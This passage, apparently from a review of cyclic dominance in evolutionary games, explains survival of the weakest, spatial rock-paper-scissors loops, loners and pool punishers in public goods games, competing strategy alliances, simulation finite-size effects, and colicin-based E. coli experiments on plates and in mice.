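This effect is known as "survival of the weakest". In *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) credit Kei-ichi Tainaka with first reporting it and add that the main loser is often the weakened strategy's predator. *Environment driven oscillation in an off-lattice May–Leonard model* gives a stronger version, in which the species with the lowest invasion rate reaches the highest share. The equations do not always give that result. In the numerical example above, B has the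 lowest rate but C has the largest share.

A well-mixed population that starts away from the steady shares follows a closed orbit around them, and the starting mixture determines how wide the orbit is. Averaged over a full orbit, each share equals its steady value. The orbit is closed because the product of the three shares, each raised to the power of its own steady value, stays constant under these equations. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2009) use this fact in *Zero-One Survival Behavior of Cyclically Competing Species*.

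In a finite population, chance moves the shares from one orbit to another until one strategy dies out and the cycle breaks. One of the two remaining strategies then eliminates the other. This takes time proportional to the population size. When Berr and colleagues simulated thousands of runs, the strategy with the lowest invasion rate was the most likely to survive in populations above about 100, and its chance of surviving approached certainty as the population grew.

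The weakest strategy tends to survive because its predator is the rarest of the three. Suppose the population is 10,000 and k_A is half of each of the other two rates. On an orbit where C falls to a single individual, neither A nor B falls below about 65. C is therefore far more likely to die out first, and A then beats B.

In the numerical example, where B has the lowest rate, A is the rarest strategy and usually dies out first. B then beats C and takes over, even though C was the most common on average. In *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, a simulated run with 200 individuals ended this way.

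Very small populations follow a different pattern. With three individuals, one of each strategy, the first encounter decides the outcome, and A survives if B replaces C. The strategy least often involved in encounters then has the best chance of surviving. Berr and colleagues found that this pattern gave way to survival of the weakest as the population grew from about 20 to 100.

### Fronts and spirals on a lattice

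On a lattice, each strategy forms domains that advance into the strategy it beats, while the strategy that beats it advances from behind. The strategies therefore follow one another across the lattice in travelling fronts. These fronts wind into rotating spirals around the vortices described earlier, where all three strategies meet.

Different parts of a large lattice are at different stages of this cycle, so the overall share of each strategy stays almost constant even though individual players keep changing strategy. A strategy that disappears from one area can spread back from another, which protects all three from the extinctions that end the cycle in a small well-mixed population.

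This protection fails if players move around too much. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* reviews simulations in which winners remove losers from their sites, survivors reproduce into empty sites, and players can swap places with their neighbours. More swapping makes the spirals larger. On a lattice of 512 by 512 sites, with competition and reproduction equally fast, the spirals outgrow the lattice when the rate of swapping is about 60 times the rate of competition, and only one strategy survives. On a lattice twice as wide, all three strategies can survive with up to four times as much swapping. Faster competition makes the spirals smaller, and they eventually break into fragments.

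Permanent shortcuts between distant players can also remove the protection, much as the long-distance invasions described earlier do. With enough shortcuts, the strategies' shares oscillate across the whole population, however large it is, and when the swings are wide enough, only one strategy survives.

### How loners create a loop

In the public goods games described so far, everyone has to take part. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) lets players opt out. Loners refuse to join a group and receive a fixed income σ. If S players take part and n of them contribute, each defector earns rn/S and each cooperator earns rn/S − 1. A player who finds nobody to play with also receives σ.

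The loner's income lies between 0 and r − 1, so a loner does better than a member of a group of defectors but worse than a member of a group of cooperators. With groups of up to five, r = 3 and σ = 1, the loop works as follows:

- **Defectors beat cooperators.** Five cooperators earn 2 each, but one who switched to defection would earn 2.4.
- **Loners beat defectors.** A group of defectors earns nothing, while each loner earns 1.
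- **Cooperators beat loners.** When most players are loners, those who take part do so in small groups. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the player who made it, and two cooperators earn 2 each.

Small groups remove the dilemma because a contributor gets back more than it contributes. Even so, a defector still earns 1 more than the cooperators in the same group. Groups form at random, so a cooperator is no more likely than a defector to be grouped with other cooperators. But everyone earns more in groups with more cooperators, and more of the members there are cooperators, so cooperators can still earn more than defectors on average across all groups. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. Hauert and colleagues illustrate it with r = 5 and two groups of ten. In a group of eight cooperators and two defectors, cooperators earn 3 and defectors 4. In a group of two cooperators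 and eight defectors, cooperators earn 0 and defectors 1. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

According to Hauert and colleagues' payoff formulas for a well-mixed population, with groups of up to five and r = 3, cooperators earn more than defectors once loners exceed about 46 per cent of the population. At that threshold, a participant's group has about 3.2 members on average. This is close to the rule of thumb on EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* page that cooperation is advantageous when the typical group is smaller than r.

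In a well-mixed population with r above 2, the shares of the three strategies follow closed orbits, as in simple rock-paper-scissors. When r is 2 or less, loners predominate for long periods, interrupted by brief bursts of cooperation. The orbits depend on how players learn. For example, if players switch to whatever strategy is currently best, the population settles into a stable mixture.

For r above 2, every strategy earns σ on average over a full orbit of the cycle, so players do no better than if the public good did not exist. Hauert and colleagues named the mechanism after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. But if players could not opt out, everyone in a well-mixed population would end up defecting and earning nothing.

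### Loners on a lattice

Loners make a large difference to cooperators on a lattice. In Szabó and Hauert's game, where players collect payoffs from a single group of up to five, cooperators need r above 4.526 to survive against defectors alone. With loners earning σ = 1, they need r above only 2:

| Value of r | Strategies that survive |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Loners |
| 2 to 4.60 | Cooperators, defectors and loners |
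| Above 4.60 | Cooperators and defectors |

Below r = 2, even a group of only cooperators earns less than loners do. Above 4.60, cooperators do well enough by clustering that loners have no advantage. Hauert and colleagues found a similar pattern with groups of up to nine, where cooperators needed r above about 3.90 without loners but only above 2 with them.

As r falls towards 2, defectors become very rare, and cooperators and loners approach equal shares. The formula for a simple loop suggests that defectors disappear because their share depends on how fast cooperators replace loners, and this rate falls to zero as the payoff from full cooperation approaches the loner's income. The formula does not explain why the other two shares become equal. Raising r therefore strengthens cooperators but mostly increases the share of defectors, while the share of cooperators changes comparatively little.

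Near r = 2, defectors are so scarce that they can die out by chance on a small lattice. Cooperators then eliminate the loners and fill the lattice. This outcome is a finite-size effect, and Szabó and Hauert had to use very large lattices and carefully chosen starting patterns to avoid it.

Cooperation on a lattice does not guarantee higher payoffs either. Hauert and colleagues found that at low r the average payoff fell below σ, so the population would have been better off if everyone had been a loner.

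Loners have a similar effect in two-player games. Szabó and Fáth report that when players on a square lattice can opt out of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive no matter how much defectors gain by exploiting them. When that gain is small, loners die out because there are too few defectors to sustain them.

### A biased form of tit-for-tat

A strategy that distinguishes between partners can take the loner's place in the loop. In Wang and colleagues' game, a cooperator loses r to give a neighbour a benefit of 1. This makes r the cost-to-benefit ratio, so a higher r makes cooperation harder, whereas a higher synergy factor makes it easier.

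The third strategy, T, is a version of tit-for-tat. Ordinary tit-for-tat copies a partner's last move, but T players respond directly to their partner's strategy. They give nothing to defectors, and they scale their donations by θC when helping cooperators and by θT when helping other T players. Players average these payoffs over their four neighbours:

| Payoff to | against a cooperator | against a defector | against T |
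|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 − r | −r | θC − r |
| Defector | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 − θC r | 0 | θT(1 − r) |

At r = 0.1, defectors eliminate cooperators if there are no T players. When T players are added, with θC = 1.5 and θT = 1, all three strategies survive, and each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Defectors still beat cooperators. Cooperators beat T because a cooperator earns 1.4 from a T neighbour, who earns only 0.85. T beats defectors because T players earn 0.9 from one another, while defectors get nothing from them.

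Wang and colleagues then reduced θT to 0.1, so that two T players earn only 0.09 from each other. Although this weakens T against both rivals, T eventually took over the whole lattice. On a straight boundary with defectors, for example, a T player's lead falls from 0.675 to 0.0675.

T players take over in stages. Cooperators quickly replace most of them, but this leaves the cooperators unprotected, and defectors eliminate them. A few isolated clusters of T players remain among the defectors. Once the cooperators are gone, a T player never earns less than a neighbouring defector, so these clusters slowly spread until no defectors are left. Slow growth helps the clusters because it makes them less likely to meet cooperators before the cooperators die out.

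The weakest strategy wins because its predator dies out first, as in the finite well-mixed populations that Berr and colleagues studied. Here the explanation also requires spatial structure, because some T clusters have to be out of the cooperators' reach. Wang and colleagues confirmed mathematically that this outcome does not occur in an infinite well-mixed population.

They ran all their measurements on lattices of 600 by 600 players and report no tests on larger ones. A larger lattice could make the takeover more or less likely, because it would contain more isolated T clusters but also more places where cooperators and T players might survive together and restart the loop. The takeover could be a finite-size effect, since it requires cooperators to disappear everywhere before the T clusters reach them.

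The winning T players also cooperate very little. At θT = 0.1, each T player donates 0.01 to another and earns 0.09 from the exchange, a tenth of the 0.9 that ordinary cooperators earn from each other. Wang and colleagues caution that a population of T players counts as cooperative but is not necessarily well off.

### Individual solutions as a third strategy

The individual solution in Takesue's model works much like the loner strategy. The version described earlier led to full cooperation, which collapsed under mutation, but Takesue's original version produces cyclic dominance.

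In that version, both players get a benefit of 1.9 if at least one cooperates. Two cooperators each pay 1 and earn 0.9. A cooperator with any other partner pays 2 and earns −0.1. A defector earns 1.9 from a cooperator and nothing from anyone else. A player with an individual solution gets the benefit of 1.9 and pays a cost between 1 and 1.9.

The individual solution takes over a well-mixed population. A lone cooperator then loses 0.1 in every encounter, while everyone else makes a profit. By contrast, a lone cooperator among loners receives the loner's income until another participant appears.

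On a lattice, cooperators can overcome this disadvantage by clustering. A cooperator on a straight boundary with players who use the individual solution earns 2.6 from its four neighbours, which is more than the player opposite earns if the individual solution costs more than 1.25. At a step in the boundary, the cost must exceed 1.5 for the cooperator to earn more. When cooperators can spread in this way, the three strategies form a cycle in which cooperators beat the individual solution, the individual solution beats defectors, and defectors beat cooperators.

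The share of cooperators in the loop peaked at only 23 per cent, at an intermediate cost of the individual solution. If that cost is low, cooperators cannot displace the individual solution. If it is high, the individual solution displaces defectors more slowly, and in a simple loop that rate determines the cooperators' share.

This cooperation is modest but fairly robust. It survived in Takesue's simulations of the loop with a mutation probability of one in 10,000, which was enough to destroy full cooperation in the other version. New defectors do less damage in a loop because it already contains defectors and the strategy that beats them.

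### Winning one contest is not enough

A loop can also prevent a cooperative strategy from eliminating a rival that it beats directly. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) applies this idea to conflicts over democratic institutions. Defenders protect the institutions, disruptors undermine them, and a non-punishing public tolerates disruptors and penalises defenders who confront them. The population is well mixed.

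Topaz assumes that defenders beat disruptors. The public beats defenders because it avoids the costs of defence, some of which defenders bear even when there are no disruptors. Disruptors beat the public because it doesn't punish them. Defenders therefore drive back disruptors but then lose ground to the public, which allows disruptors to return.

The size of the payoffs determines what happens next. For each pair of strategies, one rate describes how fast the winner grows when it is rare, and another describes how fast the loser declines when it is rare. If the three rates of decline have a larger product than the three growth rates, the swings widen. The population then spends longer and longer with almost everyone using a single strategy, including disruption. If the growth rates have the larger product, all three strategies settle into a stable mixture. (In the simple loop, each winner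 gains exactly what the loser loses, so the products are equal and the orbits neither widen nor shrink.)

Defenders can do even worse if the public can also spread among disruptors, because the public and disruptors may then form a stable mixture that keeps defenders out. Suppose rare defenders grow among disruptors at a rate of 1, and decline among the public as fast as rare disruptors grow there. Defenders then die out if the public grows among disruptors at a rate of just 0.5.

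Defenders do better in Topaz's simulations of finite populations. When lost strategies could not return, the public usually disappeared first, and defenders then eliminated disruptors. Defenders took over in 73 per cent of runs with 1,000 individuals and in 89 per cent with 100,000. When random switching could bring lost strategies back, disruptors were in the majority 19 to 45 per cent of the time in populations of 1,000 or more.

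So disruptors recover indefinitely only if the public never disappears completely or keeps returning. The model also assumes that the people who tolerate disruptors are the same ones who penalise defenders. Topaz cites evidence for each tendency separately but notes that nobody has tested the link directly. Regardless of this political interpretation, a strategy can beat a rival and still fail to eliminate it if a third strategy is present.

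### Cooperation when the loop is disrupted

In *Interactive diversity disrupts cyclic dominance but maintains cooperation*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that disrupting cyclic dominance does not always reduce cooperation. They argue that earlier studies may have overstated its importance by assuming that players treat all their neighbours alike.

Their model is a prisoner's dilemma with loners. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.7 from a cooperator, and if either player opts out, both earn 0.3. Some players use the same strategy with every neighbour, as in the models above. Others, called link players, can cooperate with one neighbour, defect against another and opt out with a third.

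A link player can update its behaviour towards a neighbour by copying how either that neighbour or another one treats it. As with ordinary imitation, it is more likely to copy a neighbour that earns more.

When link players copied only the neighbour they were dealing with, adding more of them increased cooperation and reduced the swings in the three strategies' shares. On a lattice of 300 by 300 players, the loop seemed to disappear once about 35 per cent were link players. When link players mostly passed on behaviour from other neighbours, the swings were larger and cooperation fell.

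The evidence that the loop disappears is weaker on a lattice than on other networks. Jia and colleagues measured the loop's strength by how much the strategies' overall shares varied over time, and took a standard deviation below about 0.005 as a sign that it had disappeared. But different areas of a large lattice are at different stages of the cycle, so the overall shares barely change even when fronts keep moving. A small standard deviation there may therefore not mean that the loop has stopped.

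Random networks and networks with shortcuts provide better evidence. On these networks, the whole population oscillated when there were no link players, and the oscillations faded as link players were added. However, the fading is more direct evidence that the cycles are no longer synchronized than that strategies have stopped replacing one another locally.

Link players also add another way to sustain cooperation. A player who copies how a neighbour treats it will tend to return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, much as in tit-for-tat. It can protect itself from a defector while still cooperating with its other neighbours. If cooperation survives when link players are added, cyclic dominance is not necessary in that model, but it may still be necessary when players must treat all neighbours alike.

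Removing the third strategy tests more directly whether cooperation depends on it. In Szabó and Hauert's game, when r is between 2 and 4.526, cooperators survive with loners present but die out without them. Clustering alone therefore cannot sustain cooperators in that range, and players in this game cannot treat one neighbour differently from another.

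## How combinations of strategies compete with one another

In a loop of cooperators, defectors and loners, the fronts between strategies keep moving, but the overall composition stays the same. A large area of the loop can therefore expand or shrink as a unit, much like an area held by one strategy. Any stable state formed by only some of the available strategies is called a subsystem solution, and it may be a single strategy, a pair that coexists or a loop. Three strategies give seven possible combinations and eight give 255, although many of these are not stable. If several combinations are stable, the long-run outcome depends on which of them invades the others.

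### Punishers who pay in advance

With pool punishment, three strategies are enough to produce several competing solutions. In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) simulated cooperators, defectors and pool punishers. Pool punishers contribute to the public good and also pay a fixed amount into a fund for fining defectors, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. They pay even when there are no defectors.

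If a group has N contributors, γ is the cost of punishment and β is the fine, the payoffs from that group are:

| Strategy | No pool punisher in the group | At least one pool punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | rN/5 − 1 | rN/5 − 1 |
| Pool punisher | (does not arise) | rN/5 − 1 − γ |
| Defector | rN/5 | rN/5 − β |

The fine is the same whether a group has one pool punisher or several. Unlike the punishers in earlier sections, known as peer punishers, pool punishers earn less than cooperators even when no defectors are left. Over five groups, a pool punisher always earns 5γ less than a cooperator would in the same place. At γ = 0.1, a pool punisher among contributors copies a cooperating neighbour with probability 0.73. At γ = 0.01, the probability is only 0.52, so cooperators still replace pool punishers, but very slowly.

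Pool punishers can beat defectors only if the fine is large enough to make up for their costs. On a straight boundary or at a step, a defector facing a pool punisher has at least one punisher in four of its five groups. The defector pays 4β in fines, while the punisher pays 5γ, so a 0.1 rise in the cost cancels out a 0.125 rise in the fine. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same ratio in low-noise simulations, along the line that separates victory for defectors from victory for pool punishers.

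With r = 2 and a punishment cost of 0.01, the outcome changed three times as the fine rose from 0.6 to 0.7:

1. At the lowest fines, only defectors survived.
2. At slightly higher fines, pool punishers formed compact clusters and coexisted with defectors.
3. Pool punishers then took over the whole lattice.
4. At the highest fines, all three strategies survived in a loop. Pool punishers beat defectors, defectors beat cooperators, and cooperators beat pool punishers.

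The payoffs at the boundary roughly indicate where this sequence begins. At this cost, a pool punisher on a straight boundary earns more than the defector facing it if the fine exceeds 0.16, but at a step in the boundary the fine must exceed 0.76. The simulated threshold lies between these two values, as it does for plain cooperators in the basic game.

The sequence of outcomes as the fine rises depends on the cost. At a cost of 0.1, pool punishers never occupy the whole lattice in the long run, and the mixture of defectors and pool punishers is followed directly by the loop. Above a cost of 0.212, that mixture disappears, and the sequence runs from defectors to pool punishers and then to the loop.

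### Why a higher fine can reduce the number of punishers

Once the loop forms, raising the fine further steadily reduces the share of pool punishers, which is survival of the weakest in reverse. A higher fine helps pool punishers replace defectors faster, which leaves more cooperators to replace the pool punishers. Raising the cost of punishment increases the share of pool punishers.

At r = 3.8, where cooperators can coexist with defectors without punishment, a high fine can eliminate the pool punishers. With a punishment cost of 0.1, Szolnoki and colleagues found that a moderate fine made pool punishers abruptly replace cooperators through indirect territorial competition. The share of defectors then fell as the fine rose. At still higher fines cooperators returned, and eventually the pool punishers died out, leaving the same mixture of cooperators and defectors as without punishment. Defectors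 were rarest at the highest fine that still kept cooperators out. With peer punishment, by contrast, a high enough fine always eliminates defectors in these models.

### Loops in which one member is a pair

Where defectors and pool punishers can coexist, their mixture can replace pool punishers in the loop. At r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.4, this happened at fines between 0.607 and 0.660. The mixture spreads into areas of pure defectors. Cooperators spread into the mixture because fines hold back its defectors and cooperators don't share the cost of imposing them. Once cooperators have displaced the pool punishers in an area, defectors take it over, and the cycle starts again.

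This loop is easy to miss because simulations with a random start rarely produced it, even on lattices more than 5,000 players wide. Cooperators soon died out, leaving defectors and pool punishers. When Szolnoki and colleagues inserted a block of cooperators, for example 10 by 10, into this seemingly stable mixture, the cooperators spread and the loop slowly formed.

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game*, found another loop of this kind in a game without a common pool. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum of 1, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Each player has a fixed offer p and a smallest share q that it will accept, and plays both roles with each of its four neighbours.

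Empathetic players demand the same share (q) that they offer (p). The model divides them into five classes, E0 to E4, each covering a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. E1 players offer between 0.2 and 0.4, and E2 players between 0.4 and 0.6. If all players are empathetic, the fair class E2 takes over. The sixth strategy, A, can have any combination of p and q. In the case that produced the loop, A players offered 0.645 and accepted anything.

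The payoffs help explain why A and E2 coexist. If an E2 player offers 0.5, it earns 1.145 against an A player, who earns 0.855. Two A players earn 1 each. Two E2 players earn about 0.5 each on average, because usually just one of their two offers meets the other's demand. Between these two strategies, each is therefore the better reply to the other, as in a snowdrift game. An E1 player who offers 0.3 earns even more against A (1.345), and in the simulation E1 invaded the mixture of A and E2.

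Islands of E2 players grow among E1 players until A players enter the islands and turn them into a mixture of A and E2. E1 players then invade the mixture. A few E2 players sometimes survive in a large enough cluster to start a new island, and the loop repeats.

In the same game, three strategies could also coexist in two ways. At q = 0 and p = 0.02, E0, E1 and A formed rotating spirals, with each strategy beating one of the others. At p = 0.4, the same strategies separated into areas containing E0 and A and areas containing E1 and A. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* concludes from such cases that the strategies' shares are not always enough to identify the state of a spatial population.

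### Testing which mixture is stable

To find out which of two solutions is stronger, researchers let them compete across a boundary. They divide the lattice into areas, fill each area with the strategies that make up one solution, and block copying between areas. Once the strategies in each area have settled into their usual shares and spatial pattern, the researchers allow copying across the boundary and watch which side advances. Szolnoki and colleagues tested all pairs of rival solutions at once by using a patchwork that contained every possible boundary between them.

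Each mixture needs time to settle, because a loop that has not yet formed may lose to a mixture that forms faster. It also needs enough space, because a loop can lose one of its strategies in a small area. *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (2013) argues that identifying the most stable subsystem solution requires systematically comparing every pair.

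This test can also compare two loops. In a game with both peer and pool punishers, one loop consists of defectors, cooperators and pool punishers, and the other consists of defectors, peer punishers and pool punishers. Each loop can be stable on its own. According to *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, the loop with peer punishers advances when the two meet.

### A pair that beats a loop of three

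Szolnoki and Chen (2015), in *Benefits of tolerance in public goods games*, used this test to compare a pair of strategies with a loop of strategies. Their game has cooperators, defectors, loners, who receive an income of 1, and tolerant players, who pay to find out how many defectors are in each of their groups. Tolerant players contribute if the number is below a threshold and otherwise act as loners. With a threshold of 2, they contribute when a group has one defector but not when it has two.

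When r = 2.7 and the cost of inspection is 0.15, five tolerant players in a group earn 1.55 each. If one of them becomes a defector, it earns 2.16 and the other four earn 1.01 each. If two become defectors, the three tolerant players withdraw and earn 0.85 each, while the defectors earn nothing. Defectors therefore do well only when they are rare, and they coexist in small numbers with tolerant players.

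Cooperators, defectors and loners can also form a stable loop at these settings. Szolnoki and Chen let the loop and the pair settle in separate areas of a lattice of 200 by 200 players and then opened the boundary. What happened next depended on which member of the loop was at the boundary:

- **Cooperators** spread among the tolerant players, because they do not pay for inspection. Defectors followed and replaced the cooperators, and tolerant players then reduced the defectors to their usual low level.
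- **Defectors** lost ground to tolerant players straight away.
- **Loners** also lost ground. Both on a straight boundary and at a step, a tolerant player earns 6.05 from its five groups and the loner opposite earns 5.

The loop's area shrank to a narrow strip. In a strip about as wide as a single patch, one strategy dies out and cannot return from elsewhere. One of the remaining two then eliminates the other, and the pair can easily take over the strip, which now contains only one strategy. The loop had reached this stage about 210 Monte Carlo steps after the boundary opened.

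The outcome also affects how much players earn. Loners limit the average payoff in the loop to about their own income, whereas tolerant players can raise it almost to the level of full cooperation. Tolerating one defector even reduced the number of defectors, because tolerant players kept the benefits of cooperation, which loners give up.

Small changes in payoffs can decide which combination of strategies wins. In *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2016) added tolerant players with different thresholds. M1 players withdraw if there is even one defector, while M2 players tolerate one. At an inspection cost of 0.35, one half of a lattice 2,400 players wide contained the loop of cooperators, defectors and loners, and the other half contained cooperators, defectors, M1 and M2. Each half settled for 20,000 steps before the boundary opened.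 The loop with loners won at r = 2.80 and the mixture with M1 and M2 won at r = 2.81, although both were stable on their own at both values.

### How simulations can give the wrong answer

Most simulations start with the strategies in random positions, which favours combinations that form quickly. In the pool-punishment game at r = 2, with a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a random start on a lattice of 390 by 390 players left only pool punishers after 1,000 steps. When Szolnoki and colleagues instead started with large areas of each strategy on a lattice of the same size, all three strategies survived in a loop. They then placed the two outcomes side by side, and the loop took over the area held by pool punishers.

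The pool punishers' victory was therefore a finite-size effect, like the excluders' defeat on small lattices. The loop emerged from a random start only when the lattice was more than 1,500 players wide, with about 15 times as many players. In the game with both peer and pool punishers, Szolnoki and colleagues found settings where even a width of 7,200 was not enough, so they had to use prepared starts.

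The order in which strategies die out can determine which ones survive. In the game with several levels of tolerance, at r = 2.97 and an inspection cost of 0.35, a simulation that started from a random arrangement on a lattice of 200 by 200 players ended with defectors and M2. Szolnoki and Perc then inserted small patches of cooperators, loners and M1. The loners and cooperators died out again, but M1 and M2 together eliminated the defectors. M2 was better at removing cooperators and loners, while M1 was better at beating defectors.

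M1 can do this only if it outlives the cooperators, and on small lattices it usually died out before them. At some settings, M1 and M2 never won on lattices of 500 by 500 players but always won on those of 6,000 by 6,000.

The victory of M1 and M2 depends on cooperators staying extinct. Once defectors are gone, inspection still lowers the payoffs of both tolerant strategies in five groups. A single cooperator would earn 1.75 more than a tolerant player in the same place, so cooperators could spread if mutation brought them back. When only M1 and M2 remain, they earn the same, so neutral drift would eventually remove one of them.

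Szolnoki and Perc argue that solutions found only on huge lattices can still be relevant to real populations, because a large lattice simply makes it likely that every local starting pattern will occur somewhere. Once a solution has formed, it can persist in a much smaller population, and people could also create the right starting pattern on purpose. The pool-punishment loop, for example, survived on a lattice of 390 by 390 players after a prepared start. But the shrinking strip in the tolerance game shows that a loop can't survive in an arbitrarily small space, so the minimum population size depends on the solution.

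Some settings can lead to more than one final outcome. In the pool-punishment game at r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.4, with fines just below 1.30, the three strategies' shares swung more and more widely until one strategy died out. If cooperators disappeared first, pool punishers took over. If pool punishers disappeared first, defectors eliminated the cooperators and took over.

### What makes one alliance stronger than another

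In ecological models, the modeller sets the invasion rates directly, which makes it easier to see why one combination beats another. In *Defensive alliances in spatial models of cyclical population interactions*, Szabó and Czárán define a defensive alliance as a loop whose members protect one another from outsiders. If an outsider attacks one member, that member's predator in the loop also preys on the outsider.

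This protection works better when members invade one another quickly, because a defender is more likely to arrive in time. In *Cyclical interactions with alliance-specific heterogeneous invasion rates*, Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó let two loops of three species each compete, with members invading one another at a rate of 1 in one loop and 0.8 in the other. The faster loop won even when its members attacked outsiders at a rate of only 0.886, compared with 1 for the slower loop. It first fell to as little as 0.5 per cent of the lattice, but its remaining clusters then grew until they filled it. At an attack rate of 0.884, the faster loop died out.

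To check this result, Perc and colleagues set up 64 straight boundaries between the two loops on a lattice of 3,200 by 3,200 sites. The eventual winner advanced across these boundaries into the other loop's territory. The early losses from a random start were therefore a poor guide to which loop was stronger.

*Equal partners do better in defensive alliances* (2020) compares a loop whose members all invade at the same rate with one whose rates differ. The loop with equal rates can win even if the other is faster on average. Unequal rates let one species form large uniform areas, where an outsider that preys on it can spread without meeting a defender.

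Smaller alliances also tend to do better. *Competition among alliances of different sizes* (de Oliveira and Szolnoki, 2022) simulated six species that could form a pair, loops of three or a loop of four. The two species in the pair did not prey on each other but sometimes swapped places when they met. This kept them mixed, so each could protect the other from its predators. When all invasion rates were 1, the pair won if its members swapped places in more than about 2.7 per cent of their meetings.

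Loops could win only when swaps were very rare. With swaps in 1 per cent of meetings, the loop of four won if its members invaded one another often and attacks between the loop and the pair were moderately frequent. When those attacks became almost as frequent as the invasions inside the loop of four, the rates in the loops of three became more equal, and one of these loops won instead. The loop of four and the pair did not coexist even when attacks between them were very rare. When only 5 in 10,000 meetings between their members led to an invasion, the pair still won after about a million steps on a 250 by 250 lattice.

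Szolnoki and Perc (2022), in *Oppressed species can form a winning pair in a multi-species ecosystem*, show how such a pair can win without advancing along a single front. Their model has four species, numbered 0 to 3, and each preys on the next in the loop 0, 2, 1, 3 and back to 0. Species 0 and 1 can also invade each other, and adjacent individuals of species 2 and 3 sometimes swap places. If the invasions between 0 and 1 are biased, a loop of three species can form in which either 2 or 3 is the rarest, depending on the direction of the bias. Szolnoki and Perc call species 2 and 3 "oppressed".

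When species 0 and 1 were equally likely to invade each other and there were no swaps, all four species survived in the loop. But when species 2 and 3 swapped places in more than 2.2 per cent of their meetings, they took over the lattice. If species 0 attacked 2, a neighbouring 3 could beat the 0, and if species 1 attacked 3, a neighbouring 2 could beat the 1.

At first the loop spread as it would without swaps, because invasions were far more frequent. Small mixed patches of 2 and 3 then appeared in many places and persisted. They grew around parts of the loop and cut it into islands. As in the narrow strip of the tolerance game, the loop's species could not all survive in such small areas, and the pair took over each island once only one species was left there.

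In *Mobility-Dependent Selection of Competing Strategy Associations*, Dobrinevski, Alava and colleagues (2014) modelled four strains of bacteria that could form either a loop of three or a pair that did not compete with each other. The loop won when neighbours rarely swapped places, but the pair won when the rate of swapping rose above a critical value. This value depended on the starting mixture, and starting with more of one member of the pair sometimes favoured the loop.

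A third combination can also change the result of a contest between two others. In *When faster rotation is harmful*, Szolnoki and Chen (2024) studied two loops of three species each. In the weaker loop, a species sometimes failed to invade if its own predator was nearby. Speeding up the invasions within that loop at first let it win, but speeding them up further made it lose again.

The weaker loop lost even though it could still beat the other loop directly. Where the two loops met, one species from each sometimes formed a mixed patch in which neither preyed on the other. These patches invaded the weaker loop because the species that should have defended it often had its own predator nearby. The stronger loop then eliminated the patches and took over the lattice.

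The advantage of small alliances extends only partly to public goods games, where payoffs determine the invasion rates. Tolerant players and defectors together beat a loop of three strategies, which fits the pattern. But at some fines, a small block of cooperators is enough to turn the stable pair of defectors and pool punishers into a loop.

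## Evidence from bacteria and from people

Bacteria are the closest laboratory counterpart to these models, because colonies on a plate compete mainly at their edges. A fast-growing strain takes over space much as a successful strategy does in the models, although it spreads through growth rather than imitation.

### Three strains of E. coli on plates

In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale built a rock-paper-scissors loop from three strains of *E. coli*. The producer strain makes a colicin, a toxin that kills related bacteria. The sensitive strain has no defence against it. The resistant strain survives because the toxin can no longer enter its cells easily, but the same change makes it absorb nutrients less well. The producer grows slowest, partly because some of its cells burst to release the toxin. So the producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant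 one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. On plates, the resistant strain doubled 0.73 times as often as the sensitive strain and 1.90 times as often as the producer.

The biologists started each plate with 31 droplets of the three strains in random positions. Every 24 hours they pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred a sample of the bacteria and kept the spatial pattern. For a second set of plates, they pressed the old plate down several times at random angles, which scrambled the pattern. A third set of cultures grew in shaken flasks. Each treatment had three replicates and lasted a week, or about 66 generations.

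All three strains survived on the undisturbed plates. Photographs showed the resistant strain advancing into the producer's territory and the producer into the sensitive strain's. The sensitive and resistant strains looked too alike for anyone to see the front between them. On the scrambled plates and in the flasks, the sensitive strain and then the producer fell below the detection limit, leaving the resistant strain.

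The scrambled plates are the most informative comparison because they had the same surface and food as the undisturbed plates and differed only in the pattern of the bacteria. This makes the experiment good evidence that a loop of this kind needs local interaction. It is less informative about how long the loop can last, since the biologists stopped after a week because sensitive bacteria kept mutating into resistant ones, which their model did not allow for.

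Colicin production also creates a free-rider problem. The review *Spatial structure* (2026) explains that in a well-mixed culture, producers use resources to make the toxin, but all surviving cells benefit from the killing. On a surface, however, a producer can move into the space it clears around itself.

In a later experiment, reported in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (2020), each of three engineered strains of *E. coli* made a different toxin, called a colicin, and was immune to the colicin of the strain it was meant to beat. One colicin blocked protein production, another broke down DNA and the third damaged the cell membrane, so the three links of the loop differed in strength. The weakest strain did best, as theory predicts for unequal loops.

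### The same loop in mice

In 2004, a Yale team tested the colicin loop in live mice. They gave 72 mice an antibiotic to clear out competing gut bacteria before infecting them. Each cage held three mice, each infected with a different strain, and bacteria could spread between them. The team used 12 cages for colicin E1 and 12 for colicin E2.

Across the E1 cages, the dominant strain in a mouse changed at least 98 times in total over 12 weeks, and statistical tests supported all three replacements that the loop predicts. In the E2 cages, the dominant strain changed only 43 times, and the sensitive strain disappeared too early to test whether it could displace the resistant one. The team therefore added a mouse carrying the sensitive strain to cages where only the resistant strain remained. The sensitive strain took over in 11 of 16 mice, a result just short of conventional statistical significance.

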